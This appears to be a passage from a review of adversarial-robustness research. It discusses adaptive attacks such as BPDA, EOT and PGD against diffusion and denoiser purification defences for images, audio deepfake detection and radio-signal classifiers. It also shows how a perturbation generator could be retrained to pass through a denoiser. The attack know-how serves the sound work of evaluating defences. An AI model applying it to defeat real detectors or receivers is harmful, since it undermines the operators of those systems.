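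Some defences hide the gradient that an attacker needs. Choosing a codeword is a discrete step with no useful gradient, and a random defence gives a different gradient each time. Attackers standardly handle the first problem by replacing the step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients (BPDA), and the second by averaging the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) used both methods to test an image purifier, with up to 200 PGD steps. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic describe neither, so part of the robustness they measured may be due to poor gradients in the attack.

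Such tests are also feasible for signals. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) purified speech before checking whether it was synthetic, and attacked the whole system with 20 PGD steps and 8 random draws per step. This required 160 runs of the purifier per recording, so the test covered only 240 recordings. With one of the two detectors tested, the new defence still had the lowest combined error, at 14.2% compared with 18.3% for ordinary diffusion purification.

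A generator can adapt in the same way. If P is the denoiser, the attacker only has to insert it into the training objective of Bahramali and colleagues:

max_G E_z [ Σ_y ℓ( f(P(y + G(z))), f(P(y)) ) ]

The gradient then passes through P to the generator. Bahramali and colleagues retrained their generator in a similar way to get past a receiver that subtracted the generator's average output. Sinha and Soysal reported no such test of their hardened classifier.

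Liu and colleagues' denoiser would be an easy target for such retraining. It adds no random noise and runs once per signal, so its gradient is exact and takes little computation. An attacker transmitting over the air would not have the receiver's copy, but could train another from clean recordings in little more than an hour. It is unknown whether perturbations that defeat one copy also defeat another. An intruder who never learns that the receiver uses a denoiser would have no reason to attempt the retraining.
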